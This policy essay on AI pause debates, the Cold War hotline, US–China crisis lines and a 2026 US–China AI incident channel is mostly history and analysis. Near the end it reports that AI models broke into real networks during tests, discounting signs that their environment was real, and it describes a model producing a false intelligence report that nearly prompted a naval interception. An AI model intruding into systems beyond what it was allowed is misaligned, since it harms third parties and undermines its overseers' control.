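Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a global pause (PBS, *Connections with Evan Dawson*). In an interview with Hastings-Woodhouse, *#6 Holly Elmore on pausing AI, protesting, warning shots & more*, she discussed the danger of relying on warning shots, meaning AI accidents bad enough to persuade governments to act but not catastrophic. A plan to prepare now and stop later depends on a similar warning coming in time.

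Campaigners for an immediate pause have further reasons to distrust a plan that only prepares for one. Nobody can identify the last safe moment to stop. Public demand for a pause takes years to build, so even people who want one later have to start asking now. Preparation also lets officials and companies claim that they are acting. A programme of chip registers and emergency exercises could meet all its milestones while developers trained steadily more dangerous models.

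The 1963 test ban is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI halt. The superpowers agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they went on testing underground for more than 25 years. The partial ban removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, which arguably also removed much of the pressure for a complete ban.

Supporters of preparation reply that a stop without machinery would be hard to enforce and might not last. If governments announced a pause tomorrow, they would have no register for checking whether anyone was breaking it. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky thought the world was far from ready even for early models that could cause a catastrophe, but he worried that campaigning for an immediate pause might produce a partial one, with rules in only some countries. Preparation might also attract people who reject a pause today but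 would accept one if tests showed that a model was dangerous.

Delaying a halt to prepare for it will not win over everyone. Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, wrote in the comments on her essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that she did not see how a delay beforehand "changes anything". Opponents like her still consider a better-prepared halt a bad idea.

The reply is most convincing when the preparations include a trigger, such as a test result that would oblige governments to stop or at least to vote on stopping. The hotline needed no trigger, because a leader could send a message at any time. If governments build an Off Switch without a trigger, they postpone the whole political fight until the emergency, and the campaigners' suspicion seems fair. Governments could also build a register while the public argues about a pause. MIRI, which wants a halt now and recommends the Off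 Switch as a fallback, already takes roughly that position.

### Evidence for and against each view

Future events could strengthen or weaken each of the four views.

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Only technical exchange is realistic | Talks improve how either country tests its models, and break down when negotiators raise limits | The two countries agree on a reciprocal limit and keep it |
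| Crisis measures embolden | Either military takes greater risks with autonomous systems once a link is working | China uses the link promptly in a serious incident, and neither side grows bolder |
| Limits cost the leader its lead | A country that is behind catches up under a cap, or trains above it in secret | Inspectors can detect violations, or leading developers lose control of their own systems |
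| Preparation replaces a stop | Governments build registers, then let developers pass a danger level they had agreed on | A government uses machinery it built in advance to stop a real training run |

Some of this evidence will be slow to arrive. In mid-November 2026 the two governments were still developing the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Even once the channel opens, silence would be hard to interpret, since Beijing could be ignoring it or there might have been no serious incident. Greater risk-taking would be just as hard to interpret, because a military that deploys more autonomous weapons after a link opens might have deployed them anyway. The Cold War arrangements have been in use for decades, so their history can at least show whether the superpowers took more risks once they had a hotline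 and rules at sea, and whether better monitoring brought a test ban any closer.

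## How the Moscow–Washington hotline was used in crises

### From disarmament packages to a separate offer

A direct line between the two leaders was proposed years before their governments agreed on one. Miller, in *Nuclear Hotlines*, finds an unsuccessful proposal as early as 1958, when experts from East and West discussed surprise attack in Geneva without results. In April 1961 American intelligence analysts considered a telephone link between Kennedy and Khrushchev. A draft of the CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) describes the proposal as a way "to dispel critical uncertainties rapidly and authoritatively".

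In 1962 both governments included better communication between leaders in their plans for general and complete disarmament. The idea stalled there, and FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* reports that Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its programme. That July a reporter asked Kennedy whether he planned an emergency telephone line to Khrushchev. Kennedy said he did not, because the problem was "a difference of viewpoint" rather than communications, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*.

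The missile crisis came three months later. Time magazine reported the following spring that some exchanges between the leaders took as long as seven hours. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. A faster link would have brought both letters sooner, but Kennedy would still have had to choose which to answer.

On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a paper to the Geneva disarmament conference on reducing the risk of war from "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". It proposed a communications link between capitals as one of several measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, to Washington's surprise. Direct talks began four days later, the two delegations signed on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

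Both governments had tied the hotline to general disarmament, but Moscow agreed to the hotline once it no longer had to accept the rest of the package. This supports the case for beginning an AI agreement with small, separate measures, although general disarmament never followed.

### Cable, radio and paper tape

The main circuit ran through about 10,000 miles of cable via London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). A backup radio circuit ran through Tangier, and operators had to be able to switch to it promptly if the cable failed. A bulldozer cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. Static and bad weather sometimes disabled the link too, according to Time's *Untangling the Hot Line*.

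Under the annex to the 1963 memorandum, which FAS reproduces, each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters free of charge, so the Pentagon could print messages in Russian and Moscow could print them in English. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving government's translators translated the message.

The cipher machine enciphered a message by combining it with random characters from a paper tape. The receiving machine used an identical tape to remove them. If operators use each tape only once, nobody without a copy can read the message. Each government prepared the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. The United States supplied the cipher machines, and the Soviet Union paid for its set.

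Operators filled the regular test messages with harmless text, such as extracts from Shakespeare and Chekhov. The American staff took care to avoid anything a Soviet reader might see as an allusion.

When a real message arrived, the Pentagon team sent the Russian text and a translation to the White House Situation Room. If the message seemed to announce an imminent disaster, such as an accidental nuclear strike, the team would telephone the gist first. The Moscow end was near Khrushchev's office, and his staff had arranged to send him copies wherever he was, according to Realtime1960s' *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*.

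Kennedy preferred text because he wanted time to think and feared that a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. Text also lets a reader go back and check a single word, which mattered in 1967.

### No duty to send, answer or hold back

The memorandum required the two governments only to maintain the link and deliver messages. It never required either leader to send a message, answer one, or refrain from any action during an exchange. The American paper of December 1962 had argued against listing in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link, and added that using it for non-emergencies would do no harm.

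The agreement therefore imposed few obligations on either side. A leader could stay silent through a crisis without violating it, as long as his operators kept the machines running. Even so, the Republican Party complained in its 1964 platform that Kennedy had opened a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend".

### Twenty messages in June 1967

The Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours is the best test of the hotline because the United States has declassified the messages. Washington supported Israel, Moscow armed Egypt and Syria, and both had warships in the Mediterranean.

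Neither leader used the link in the weeks of rising tension before the war. Miller cites the researchers Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who take Moscow's not using it as a sign that Moscow was not interested in preventing the fighting.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message on the morning of 5 June 1967, a few hours after the Six-Day War began. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, this was the first substantive message since the line opened, and he and President Johnson exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. The Arms Control Association dates the first use to November 1963, after Kennedy's assassination, though that use may not have counted as substantive. Outsiders knew little of the 1967 exchange at the time. JTA's *‘Reader’s Digest’ Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968) describes a magazine article from that year, based on interviews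 with participants, that put the number of uses during the war at five.

Kosygin asked President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence on Israel. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson promised to "exercise all our influence to bring hostilities to an end". His first message began "Comrade Kosygin" because the American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier and were told to use that form. Officials in Moscow wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, told the story the following year in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

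#### Eight hours on 6 June

On the second day Johnson suggested that Moscow support a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. His answer reached Johnson eight minutes after the Soviet operators sent it, according to the timings in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

While Johnson waited, the Soviet ambassador at the UN agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. In his words, "The Russians suffered from a communications problem". The problem was between Moscow and its own ambassador in New York, so the hotline could not help.

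The hotline's speed also caused a problem in 1967. Miller cites the Simons' finding that leaders failed to take account of an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages.

#### The *Liberty* on 8 June

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy sent armed aircraft from its carriers towards the ship. Soviet forces could have mistaken this for American entry into the war, so Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Moscow received the message seven minutes after the Americans sent it. Within the hour Kosygin replied that he had passed the news to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

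Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him that this was one of the reasons for having the link. Thompson called it "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. The episode is the closest historical match for Ruhl's scenario of a stray American craft in the South China Sea.

Documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that an American diplomat had already telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington with the same explanation an hour earlier. The hotline still helped by getting the president's own word to the premier quickly, without waiting for the embassy to report home.

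The explanation was also not quite accurate. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet had authorised the pilots to use force, "including destruction as necessary", to protect the *Liberty*. He had recalled them by the time Johnson's message went out. Johnson may not have known these details, but Kosygin had no way to check them.

#### Kosygin's warning on 10 June

By 10 June the fighting had ended except in Syria, where Israeli troops were taking the Golan Heights. The American and Soviet leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. All times are in Washington time.

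| Sent | From | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | Kosygin | Israel must stop within hours, or Moscow will take action, "including military" |
| 9:39 | Johnson | Israel has promised a ceasefire and says it believes the firing has stopped |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | That is wrong: Israel is advancing towards Damascus |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Israel denies any advance; has Moscow pressed Syria to stop as well? |
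| 11:31 | Kosygin | Damascus reports continued fighting near Kuneitra; the leaders should stay in contact |
| 11:58 | Johnson | The fighting now appears to be ending |

In the first message, Kosygin warned that Soviet action might bring a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". Johnson's advisers debated whether Moscow meant to send forces or was testing the United States. Some worried that too polite a reply would look like backing down, but Johnson chose a calm one.

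The Americans could not tell whether it was true. Kosygin was in constant contact with Damascus, while Washington could not reach the Syrian government. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to get news through friendly countries that still had diplomats there. Thompson remembered that the people in the room thought the Israelis were probably still advancing, even as Johnson passed on Israel's assurances. A senior State Department official told the Israeli ambassador that the assurances had better be correct "or our credibility with the Russians would suffer". The advisers finally learned from a televised session of the UN Security Council that Israel would accept the UN observers' terms for a ceasefire.

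Johnson also sent Moscow a message by moving the Sixth Fleet. While he was out of the room, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested turning the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were shadowing it and would report the turn to Moscow at once. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Johnson came back and said, "Yes, go ahead and do it." The written order described the movement as "precautionary only", limited how far east and south the ships could go, and barred commanders from giving the press a reason. None of Johnson's three hotline messages that day mentioned the fleet.

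Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this one critical moment, and that the crisis eased at least partly because Israel had taken the ground it wanted. Miller seems right that the Soviet warning sent over the hotline made things worse, although an angry Soviet government could have delivered the same threat through its ambassador. The hotline let Johnson answer within 35 minutes of reading the warning, but if he had replied with a threat, Kosygin would have received it just as quickly.

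### Pressure over Pakistan and Afghanistan

The published record after 1967 is much thinner because neither government has released an official list of uses. It suggests that American presidents came to use the hotline as Kosygin had.

During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, Richard Nixon's government wanted Moscow to restrain India. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". In it Nixon told the Soviet leadership that time was short to avoid "consequences neither of us want". Kosygin had likewise used his 1967 warning to press the other superpower to restrain a country it supported.

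Nixon used the hotline again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. FAS's account cites this as further proof of the hotline's worth but does not describe the messages, so it is little help in judging whether they calmed either side.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter said he had used the hotline to send the toughest message of his presidency. The hotline worked, in that it delivered his protest, but the Soviet government did not change course, and its troops stayed in Afghanistan for more than nine years.

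The 1963 memorandum placed no conditions on what a leader could say, so these uses were not misuse. They may even have done some good, because a rival who knows exactly how angry the other side is can avoid a step that would start a war. Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of the hotline, also wrote about how leaders might misuse it. Miller warns that a dishonest government could deceive its rival by sending false information over a hotline.

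### An agreed list of emergencies

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. They had negotiated it alongside the first talks on limiting strategic weapons, and it added a duty to communicate, which the 1963 memorandum lacked. Each side had to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon if it could raise the risk of nuclear war. Each also had to use the hotline to give notice of certain military activities that the other might misread, such as missile launches.

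This sequence helps the case for setting up such systems early, because the link had already been running for eight years and the governments could give it new uses without designing another.

Each government judged for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report, and neither had inspectors who could discover an accident that the other had kept quiet. A government whose missile has gone off by mistake has its own reason to tell its rival, which may otherwise retaliate. A government that has lost control of an AI system might have the same motive if the system was attacking the other country's networks. It would have less reason to report an accident that nobody abroad had noticed, particularly if the report revealed how capable its systems were.

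### Satellites, fax machines and email

On the day they signed the accidents agreement, the two governments also agreed to add two satellite circuits to the hotline, an American one through Intelsat and a Soviet one through Molniya satellites. Under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement*, each country would build a ground station for the other's satellite system and could set up as many terminals as it liked, with equipment to switch quickly between them. Several terminals and routes would be harder to knock out than a single cable. The satellite circuits began service in January 1978, more than six years later. The radio circuit then closed, and the cable remained as a backup.

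Ronald Reagan proposed the next improvement to the hotline in May 1983, when relations were very bad. Negotiators met four times over the following year and agreed in July 1984 to add fax machines, so that leaders could exchange maps and drawings as well as text. The State Department's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) shows how closely both sides had to cooperate on small things. They would use the same make and model of fax machine, and the United States would at first specify the format of the cipher keys, which came on floppy disks. The faxes entered service in 1986. According to Geselowitz, a historian of engineering, email replaced them at the start of 2008, with satellites as the main route and a fibre-optic cable as a backup.

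None of the improvements settled whether the link would work in a nuclear war. Schelling argued that the link would matter most in such a war, because two countries that had stumbled into one would need a way to arrange its end. But a group at Harvard warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". In 1991 the strategist Desmond Ball concluded that the hotline's designers had not built it to work in wartime. He called the cost of a better one "virtually insignificant" compared with its possible value. Miller, who cites both, still thought in 2020 that the link needed strengthening.

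An AI emergency could also undermine trust in a link. If an AI system had broken into government networks, leaders might doubt even an email with the right cipher. The old paper-tape teleprinters gave intruders fewer ways in, and a channel for AI incidents might need an equally simple backup.

Parks reports in *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* that the hotline is still in service. Lower-level lines have sometimes been used far more often. Miller cites 2017 press reports that officers at the American and Russian centres directing air operations over Syria used their line as often as ten or twelve times a day. Those officers had a practical reason to call because their aircraft shared the same airspace, whereas a message between presidents is itself significant.

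### Communication and restraint

Critics such as Freeman and McFarland report a Chinese fear that crisis links embolden the stronger side. The events of 1967 only weakly support this fear. Johnson moved his fleet towards the fighting while he had a working line to Moscow, but he relied on Soviet submarines to notice the ships. If he had counted on the line to make the move safe, he would presumably have used it to explain what the ships were doing. Neither side used the line before the war, which better fits another of the critics' points, that a government may leave a link unused when it sees no advantage in calming things down.

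The Six-Day War of 1967 supports the claim that having a link ready saves time. Kosygin and Johnson were in contact within hours of the first shots, and nobody had to arrange a route, a cipher or a translator first. On 6 June, however, most of the delay came from a leader making up his mind. In an AI emergency, experts in each government would need to explain what had happened before either leader could write a useful message, so practising this within each government might save more time than a faster link.

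A hotline also provides no way to verify the claims sent over it. If Beijing wrote that a Chinese company had stopped a dangerous training run, an American president would be in much the same position as Johnson when Kosygin wrote about Damascus, and would need another source to confirm it, such as inspectors or records from the chips. A president who received a demand to stop an American run would also need the power to stop it, whereas Johnson could press Israel for a ceasefire but could not order one.

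Schelling had expected the hotline to be the first of many preparations for managing a crisis. In 1984 he wrote that it was not the last step, but that it "certainly did not initiate a proliferation of preparatory measures". Three years later, when the hotline was 24 years old, the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital that exchange routine notices about missiles and other weapons.

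Of the 1967 messages, Kosygin's warning on the morning of 10 June comes closest to being evidence that the hotline encouraged restraint. After reading it, a senior American official left the meeting to press the Israeli ambassador for an immediate ceasefire. The warning probably added urgency, but Johnson's secretary of state had sent Israel much the same demand the night before.

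## American lines to Beijing and the 2026 AI incident channel

The hotline's record comes from Washington and Moscow, but the two countries that lead in AI are the United States and China. The United States has had crisis lines to Beijing since 1998, and on the public record Chinese officials have usually left American calls unanswered when relations were at their worst. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add a channel for AI incidents.

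### The lines since 1998

Washington and Beijing began negotiating a link between their leaders after a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. In April 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure presidential telephone line, which would let the leaders speak "rapidly, directly and candidly", as Freeman and McFarland recount.

A line between the two defence ministries took longer. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, and China agreed only in February 2008. The two militaries added video in 2015. They also agreed to use the line for the notices of major military activities that they had promised each other in 2014. A hotline for cybercrime and related issues followed in 2016.

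The presidential and defence lines to Beijing carry speech, whereas Washington and Moscow chose text for their hotline. An official who picks up a telephone has to say something at once, and this mattered in Beijing.

### Six attempts to get through

Freeman and McFarland describe five failures and one success.

| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Bill Clinton calls Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days and suspends military contacts |
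| 2001 | A US Navy intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide in mid-air | The US ambassador in Beijing calls the foreign ministry | The ministry waits 12 hours to answer |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | Radio messages ask for the drone back | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears that Trump will start a crisis before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, uses the defence line | His counterpart takes the call and Milley reassures him |
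| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023 | The US military shoots down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace | Austin calls on the defence line | China refuses the call |

Better equipment would not have changed much. In 2001 the ambassador was calling a ministry in the same city, and in 2016 the Americans seem not to have tried the defence line at all. Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's message in 1962, a delay that a teleprinter could fix. The wait in 2001 was also 12 hours, but it came from people deciding whether to speak. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said in 2021 that the few American calls on the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

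The Americans made the approach in all six cases, whereas Kosygin sent the first message in June 1967. This difference matters for AI because a system for reporting incidents needs each government to volunteer bad news as well as answer the other's calls.

The list may make China look worse than it is, because it rests largely on American accounts and newspapers are more likely to report an unanswered call than a conversation that went well. Even so, the balloon incident was a hard test of the defence line, because American officials had understood that the two militaries set it up for exactly that kind of event.

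### Why Chinese officials stay silent

The limited authority of lower-level Chinese officials may explain the slow answers. Officials who talk directly to a foreign government also risk being accused of foreign influence, so they wait until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer, according to Freeman and McFarland. This explains 1999 and 2001 well, but 2023 less well. China's defence ministry gave a reason for refusing Austin's call, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, so someone had already decided to refuse it.

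Freeman and McFarland also suggest that the two governments disagree about what counts as a crisis. In 2020 Chinese officials thought American military action might be close and welcomed a call about American intentions. When Austin called in 2023, the balloon was already down, so Beijing may have seen nothing left to prevent and expected only an uncomfortable conversation about its own conduct. On this reading, Chinese officials answer when they fear what the United States will do next. Kosygin similarly used the hotline when he wanted Washington to restrain Israel.

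The Pelosi visit fits this explanation poorly. Several American officials compared it to watching "two trains on a collision path", and a government that feared a clash would have had good reason to talk. Silence makes more sense as leverage, since refusing to talk is an easy way for Beijing to show resolve. Beijing has also tended to negotiate new links once a crisis has passed. In 2014 it suspended a working group on cybersecurity after Washington indicted Chinese hackers, then signed two military understandings with the United States. Beijing can withhold contact to show anger and later restore it as a concession. The suspicion that guardrails embolden American forces would also discourage Chinese officials from making any line work too well.

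Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because for the first few days an undecided leadership looks the same as one using silence as a tactic. The remedies differ, though. If junior officials lack authority, a better procedure could help them. An agreed list of incidents could narrow a disagreement about what counts as a crisis. Neither would do much about deliberate silence unless the incident also hurt China.

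Beijing might answer an American message in some AI emergencies. If a system nobody controlled were spreading through Chinese networks, Chinese leaders would gain little by ignoring American information about how the system worked. But if an American system had embarrassed only the United States, or had damaged China and then stopped, they would have the same reasons to stay silent as in 2023.

### From Geneva to New York

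The two governments had already tried an AI dialogue under Joe Biden, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The dialogue did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. By contrast, the Moscow hotline opened less than three months before Kennedy's death, and his successors kept it.

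Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

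The weeks before that meeting were tense. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, probably with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Both governments also distrusted calls to slow AI down. Trump called warnings of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both sides later softened their language.

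Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. They mainly discussed trade but also talked about AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok report that Bessent did not explain how it would work.

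China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular economic and trade consultations, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks gave the AI dialogue an existing forum with senior officials. But a breakdown over tariffs might interrupt the AI talks too, and trade negotiators are not an obvious choice to handle an emergency involving a runaway AI system.

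### The texts of 25 and 26 September

The White House published its account of the summit on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. Each account has three sentences on the AI dialogue and channel, which differ slightly in wording but not in substance.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
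| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The change from AI to SI is mostly Trump's preference. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Someone looking for an excuse could argue that an "SI incident" must involve superintelligence in the researchers' sense, not just any AI. The ambiguity matters less because neither government has published a definition of an incident either.

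The annex to the 1963 hotline memorandum specified the route of the cable and the number of teleprinters each side would supply. The AI texts have no such detail and give no opening date for the channel. The leaders may have meant to announce an intention and leave the rest to officials.

At the September summit, the two sides also promised to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, China's foreign ministry said, according to ABC News. An AI incident involving a warship or a drone could therefore fall under either the memorandum or the AI incident channel, and it is unclear from the public statements which would apply.

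### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either government promptly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes noted that he gave no start date and did not say how officials would handle an alert.

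The phrase about a country's own models does not cover every case. In one of Ruhl's scenarios for an AI hotline, the dangerous system comes from a laboratory in a third country, so neither Washington nor Beijing would be reporting on a model of its own. The phrase is also ambiguous for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an American company ran a Chinese model and lost control of it, each government could say the other should send the notice.

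Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open. Trump rejected global AI rules at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

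The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules differ in scope, since the first would cover a drone's choice of route, while the second might allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small engagement. His remarks extend the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other forces, but it is hard to know how far without an agreed text.

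It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had announced no date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government seems to have announced that officials had held a separate round. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The White House could therefore count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, although that conversation would not have settled who answers the channel at night.

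Neither government seems to have announced that the channel is working. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The topics known to be on their agenda are a set of tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. They could also announce details of the AI channel there, but neither has publicly promised to.

### What the governments have not made public

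The Cold War agreements were less detailed than later arms control agreements, but they contained more practical detail than the public statements about the AI channel.

| Question | Moscow–Washington link | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | From 1971, nuclear incidents that could raise the risk of war, and some planned missile launches | "Serious" incidents involving a country's own models, with no public definition |
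| Who operates it? | Military teams in the Pentagon, civilians in Moscow | Not public |
| When must the other side reply? | No deadline | No public deadline |
| How do the parties protect secrets? | A commercial cipher machine, so neither side revealed its own codes | Not public |
| Does a message oblige anyone to stop work? | No | Nothing public |

The lack of an agreed trigger for notification may cause the most trouble. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China share neither criteria for when an incident deserves notice nor an understanding of how to respond. One government might then read a technical fault as an attack. A low threshold would make real warnings hard to pick out among routine faults, while a high one would let each government decide that its own accidents did not qualify.

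Choosing an operator is difficult because so many offices have a claim. In China, the commerce ministry speaks for the trade consultations, the foreign ministry's arms control department formally covers AI, and a different department led the Geneva talks. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share AI security policy, AsiaOne reported in September, and Bessent's Treasury has done most of the public talking. Treasury officials know their Chinese counterparts well, but they would probably have to ask another department what an AI system had done.

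Protecting secrets is harder for an AI incident channel than it was for the 1963 hotline. The hotline's designers only had to protect the codes, because leaders chose what to write. A useful AI incident notice has to describe what a system did, which can reveal the system's capabilities or a network flaw it found. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with limited technical exchanges that give away nothing sensitive. These would build familiarity, but an emergency might require the details they left out.

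No public information connects the channel to halting AI work. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as covering model testing and incident communication "without a commitment to slow AI development". A government that received an alert could ask for a shutdown, but the other government could refuse, or agree and then not act.

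### A notice about Anthropic's test incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during internal tests (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September assessment, the company said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. It found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

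Suppose that one of the networks had belonged to a shipping company in Shanghai, and that the AI channel had been open.

Anthropic would have to tell the US government, which would then tell China. The public statements give companies no role in the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, considers the lack of private-sector involvement a key weakness. If Anthropic's staff had not yet noticed the break-in, or were still arguing about whether it was serious, the US government would have nothing to tell China.

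Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the break-in at the shipping company would count, depending on the definition they used. It probably would under Bessent's November description, as a serious incident involving an American model. Under his September description, the incident would have to threaten national security, and a break-in at one shipping company might not. Under a rule like that of 1971, it would count if it could raise the risk of war, which it might if the company also carried supplies for the Chinese navy.

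A notice to China would do most good in the first hours of the intrusion, before anyone at Anthropic understood the cause. Chinese security staff might see the intrusion as it happened and trace it to American computers, but they would have no way of knowing that a test had gone wrong. An early message could say only that an American company's model was responsible, that nobody had ordered the intrusion and that an investigation was under way. A full explanation might take weeks, and by then China might already have accused the United States or retaliated.

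China could first use the notice to hold off retaliating. Chinese staff could also search their networks for other traces, provided the notice said where to look. They could partly check the American account, because the intrusion should stop at the time Washington gave. Johnson had less to go on, since he could not see the fighting near Damascus. But Chinese staff could not confirm that the test had been an accident, and they could not make Anthropic suspend the model or change its tests. China might also publish the notice as proof of American hacking, which would be a strong argument in Washington against sending another.

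The channel might have added little in the actual incidents, because Anthropic published its findings and Chinese officials could read them. It would matter more if a company wanted to keep an incident quiet, or if the other government needed to know within hours. It would also matter more if China were reporting an incident to the United States, because Chinese officials would be reporting to a government that already accuses Chinese firms of theft.

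Biddle describes an AI incident in the spring of 2026 that came closer to a clash between the two countries, although no model broke into anything. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Nobody in Washington would have sent an incident notice then, because the people who had the report believed it. Asking Beijing directly might have helped, but only if the Americans had been willing to doubt their intelligence and believe the answer. A channel limited to notices of known failures would miss errors of this kind.

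### Procedures for a reluctant recipient

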